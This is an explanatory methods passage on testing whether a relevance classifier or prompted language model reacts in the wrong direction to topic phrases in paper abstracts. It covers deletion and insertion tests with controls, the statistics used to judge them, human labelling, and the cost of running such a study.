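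A test needs controls, such as a paraphrase, even when it uses repeated runs. Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than the model's randomness, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

Paraphrasing is a fairly general control, since any prompt can be reworded. For a deletion test, removing an unrelated phrase is a closer match because both edits remove text. But it can be hard to find phrases that really are irrelevant. In the title of Paper 26, for example, "specimens" looks unrelated to the virus but is part of the negative finding. The people who set the expected directions should therefore approve the controls too.

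Pairing has a further advantage. Let $t$ be the topic phrase and $c$ its control. The difference between their deletion effects is

$$D = \big[s(x \setminus t) - s(x)\big] - \big[s(x \setminus c) - s(x)\big] = s(x \setminus t) - s(x \setminus c)$$

The score of the original text cancels out of $D$. If the model happened to score the original unusually low, almost any edit would raise the score, but that rise would not affect $D$.

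The experiment also needs a check that it can detect an effect. For this check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", and the two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. For the virus, the experimenter could ask the model whether the abstract mentions MMTV. If deleting the name does not lower the score for "yes", either a synonym remains in the abstract or something is wrong with the set-up.

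### When 18% is no more than noise

Suppose an experimenter has 100 abstracts, each with four topic phrases and four controls, and counts a rise when the log-odds of relevance increase by more than 0.5. Without such a margin, about half the control deletions would count as rises, because small random changes go up as often as down. The invented results for one removal method are:

| | Score rose | Score did not rise | Share that rose |
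|---|---|---|---|
| Topic deletions | 72 | 328 | 18% |
| Control deletions | 60 | 340 | 15% |

Without the second row, the experimenter could report that the model scored abstracts higher in 72 cases after losing a phrase central to the topic, and could illustrate this with the strangest ones. The controls show that most of these rises need no explanation involving the topic. To test the difference, pool the two rates, which gives 132/800, or 0.165, and calculate

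$$z = \frac{0.18 - 0.15}{\sqrt{0.165 \times 0.835 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{400}\right)}} = \frac{0.03}{0.0262} \approx 1.1$$

If topic and control deletions had the same true rate, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 25% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to +8 percentage points.

The result does not rule out inverted sensitivity either. The experimenter would need about 2,400 deletions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

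A comparison of rates can miss strong inversions. In the example, a 15% rate of rises among the controls corresponds to random changes in the log-odds with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Suppose that 360 of the topic deletions lower the log-odds by 1.0 on average, with the same random variation, and that the other 40 raise them by a large amount. Almost none of the 360 will count as rises, so the total will be about 40, or 10%, which is below the rate for the controls even though a tenth of the topic phrases are strongly inverted.

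The experimenter can look for such a group by counting only the rises that occur with all four removal methods. If 24 topic deletions and 5 control deletions pass this stricter test, $z$ is about 3.6. That is good evidence of inversion in a small share of the 400 pairs, which is not apparent from the overall rates of 18% and 15%. The experimenter must choose this count in advance, because trying enough ways of counting will eventually produce a significant result by chance.

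### Deletions from one abstract are not independent

The calculation of $z$ treats the 800 deletions as independent, but each abstract contributes eight. If an abstract is close to a decision boundary, many of its deletions may raise the score for the same reason. Miller had the same problem with sets of questions about a single passage. On one reading test, the standard error that accounted for this grouping was about three times the ordinary one.

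His formula for paired, grouped data also works here. With $n$ pairs of topic and control deletions, and $D_{ia}$ for pair $i$ in abstract $a$, it comes to

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_a \Big(\sum_i \big(D_{ia} - \bar{D}\big)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within an abstract, and the total is then squared. If the deviations all have the same sign, the sum is large and so is the standard error. For rates, $D$ is 1 if only the topic deletion raised the score, −1 if only the control did, and 0 otherwise. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that performs paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

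Clustering can raise or lower the standard error in the example. Suppose the outcomes of any two topic deletions in the same abstract have a correlation of 0.3, as do those of any two controls. If topic and control outcomes are also correlated at 0.3, as one would expect near a boundary, pairing removes much of the shared variation. The standard error then falls from 2.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and $z$ rises to 1.4. If topic and control outcomes are uncorrelated, the standard error rises to 3.6 points and $z$ falls to 0.8. The difference is not significant in either case.

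Testing many phrases separately also makes false positives more likely. If ten phrases have no real effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem significant. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005 for ten phrases. Yang and colleagues applied it to tests in groups of twelve when they re-examined a published claim that language models react to a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exclamations and emphatic words on the smaller model.

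Such a strict threshold makes the choice of test statistic more important. Suppose a phrase occurs in 50 abstracts, and deleting it raises the score by more than the margin in 18 of them, against 8 for the controls. The difference in rates gives a p-value of about 0.02, which doesn't meet the threshold. But if $D$ in log-odds averages 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.71, the p-value is about 0.002. Both calculations use the same data, but counting the rises ignores how large they are.

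### Insert the phrase into other texts

Deleting the phrase shows how it affects the score of one abstract. To test whether it lowers relevance scores more generally, the experimenter inserts it into other abstracts and inserts a control phrase at the same positions.

The best hosts are abstracts in which the phrase should affect relevance, such as those of studies on whether another virus causes tumours. Replacing that virus's name with "MMTV" should raise the relevance score. If the score falls in most of the hosts, the model treats the name itself as evidence against relevance. If it rises in most of them, the inversion in the original abstract must depend on something else in that abstract.

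Because of the floor effect, hosts with scores in the middle of the range are preferable when the experimenter can record only labels.

### Have people label the edited texts

The expected directions are predictions about how a careful reader would label the edited abstracts, and they may be wrong. To check them, readers who know the rule should label a sample of edited abstracts mixed with some unedited ones. They should not see the model's scores, the expected directions or the original versions of the edited abstracts.

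The sample shown to readers should include both deletions that raised the score and deletions that did not. If readers see only the rises, the experimenter can learn how many were justified, but not whether the model failed to respond to other deletions that should have changed the label.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used this kind of check in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, where workers rewrote sentence pairs to change the relation between them. Three other workers judged whether each new label was correct, and the researchers settled disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data because it lacked a valid set of edits for at least one label. Abstracts require readers with more specialised knowledge, and probably produce more cases that nobody can judge.

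### What the pattern of results suggests

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and control deletions raise the score about equally often, and few rises occur with all removal methods | Noise, often near a boundary | See whether the rises disappear in abstracts with scores far from a boundary |
| "Relevant" becomes more probable, but "at least somewhat relevant" becomes less probable | Competition between classes | Compare the log-odds between each pair of classes |
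| The score rises with a mask or a broken sentence, for controls as well, but not with fluent text | Unnatural input | Try another placeholder |
| The score rises with all methods, and readers also find the edited text more relevant | Legitimate effect of the context | Keep the phrase and change the negation or exception around it |
| The score rises with all methods and more than for controls, but readers find the edited text less relevant | Spurious feature | Change the suspected feature while keeping the topic phrase |

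The last pattern is good evidence of inverted sensitivity, but it does not identify the feature responsible. A topic phrase that cancels noise in another feature can produce the same results. If the researchers trained the classifier themselves, they can train another on papers collected differently and see whether the inversion remains. With a prompted model, they can usually only change features of the text, such as mouse genetics vocabulary, and see whether the topic phrase's effect changes.

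More than one explanation can apply to the same model. For example, a placeholder might add 0.3 to every score while a few phrases also have an inverted effect. The experimenter should therefore compare the patterns for each phrase as well as across the whole collection.

### What held-out accuracy misses

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier on held-out data, labelled texts that they did not use in training. If these come from the same collection as the training texts, they contain the same accidental correlations. In the earlier example of a virus's name M and an expression E, the best predictor for the collection has an inverted response to M. It would also be the best predictor for held-out papers from that collection, so its accuracy on them would not reveal the inversion.

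Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar gap with negation. BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, and RoBERTa correctly labelled 93.9%. But BERT failed on 74.0% of sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", and RoBERTa failed on 30.2%. So the models could do well on the reviews without interpreting negation reliably.

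Minimally edited pairs are another way to expose such gaps. Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to change a film review from negative to positive, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They trained classifiers on about 1,700 of the original reviews and tested them on both versions of other reviews:

| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited versions |
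|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a linear model | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The linear model did little better than chance on the edited reviews. It had given weight to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which are associated with positive and negative reviews but gave the workers no reason to change them. BERT's accuracy fell much less on the edited reviews, but it fell sharply in natural language inference. After training on 500,000 sentence pairs, BERT classified 90.4% of the original pairs correctly and 54.3% of those in which workers had rewritten the premise.

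For literature screening, an editor could replace MMTV throughout a relevant abstract with a virus that the rule excludes. People would label both versions, and the classifier should score the original higher. The correct direction of the score change is much clearer than after a deletion, when readers may be unable to tell what is missing. But a failure might come from the model's response to the new virus's name, so it is best to use several substitutes.

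A text rarely has only one minimal edit. When two workers revised the same film review, the positions they changed overlapped by 41.6% in the shortest reviews and 16.2% in the longest, which were about as long as an abstract. BERT could also distinguish revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so even text that people have rewritten carefully may look different to a classifier.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

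A single deletion measures only one kind of dependence on a phrase. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines how researchers judge whether an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour. It presents a small constructed case in which three common criteria each rank a different explanation of the same output highest.

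The model has four features, which one can imagine as four phrases in an abstract. Its score is 20 when all of them are present. Deleting phrase 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and deleting phrases 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance values to the phrases and so select different pairs as the most important:

| Pair selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
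|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared gap between the importance an explanation gives each phrase and the fall in the score when that phrase is deleted. The explanation that selects phrases 1 and 2 matches the four single deletions exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only those two phrases leaves a score of 1, while keeping only phrases 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so phrases 2 and 3 are the better pair by sufficiency. Phrases 3 and 4 are the best pair by comprehensiveness, because deleting both lowers the score by 19.

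Someone who deleted one phrase at a time would have concluded that phrases 3 and 4 hardly mattered. The disagreement doesn't depend on inverted sensitivity either, because adding a phrase never lowers the score in this example.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria test different claims, and that anyone using an explanation must justify the criterion they chose for their purpose. They illustrate this with the reasons American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Correcting either one removes the whole 4, whereas a Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each. An applicant looking for errors to correct needs to know the full effect of 4, but someone dividing responsibility for the refusal might prefer the equal shares.

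Inverted sensitivity concerns the direction in which a phrase moves the score in a particular text, so the test should measure the signed change in score from removing that phrase. Averaging absolute changes would not distinguish a rise from a fall. If two phrases might substitute for each other, the experimenter also needs to delete them together.

### The cost for 100 abstracts

The cost depends mainly on the number of phrases and removal methods. With four topic phrases and four controls per abstract, the model has to score:

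| Texts | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 100 |
| Topic deletions (100 × 4 phrases × 4 methods) | 1,600 |
| Control deletions | 1,600 |
| Insertions (10 phrases and their controls in 40 hosts each) | 800 |
| Check that the model notices the phrase (100 abstracts, before and after deletion) | 200 |
| **Total** | **4,300** |

One call gives the probabilities for every class. If the abstract and the rule total 700 tokens, the test uses about 3 million input tokens. A model that does not provide probabilities would need perhaps 20 runs per text, or 86,000 calls. Producing the fluent versions takes another 800 calls to a model that can rewrite text.

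This takes fewer calls than masking every noun phrase in turn, as Dawood and colleagues did. Their method would take 6,000 calls for 100 abstracts with 60 noun phrases each.

People's time is likely to be the larger expense. If three readers each label 200 edited abstracts at two minutes per abstract, they need 20 hours in total. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check of a sentence pair. Revising a film review took about five minutes, and the whole study cost $10,778. Virologists would charge considerably more.

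A smaller pilot of 1,700 calls could omit the insertions and keep deletion, masking and the same controls. If some phrases look inverted, the experimenter can apply the full procedure to those phrases in new abstracts. Retesting them in the same abstracts would exaggerate the effect, because the experimenter would have chosen them partly for results that were due to chance.
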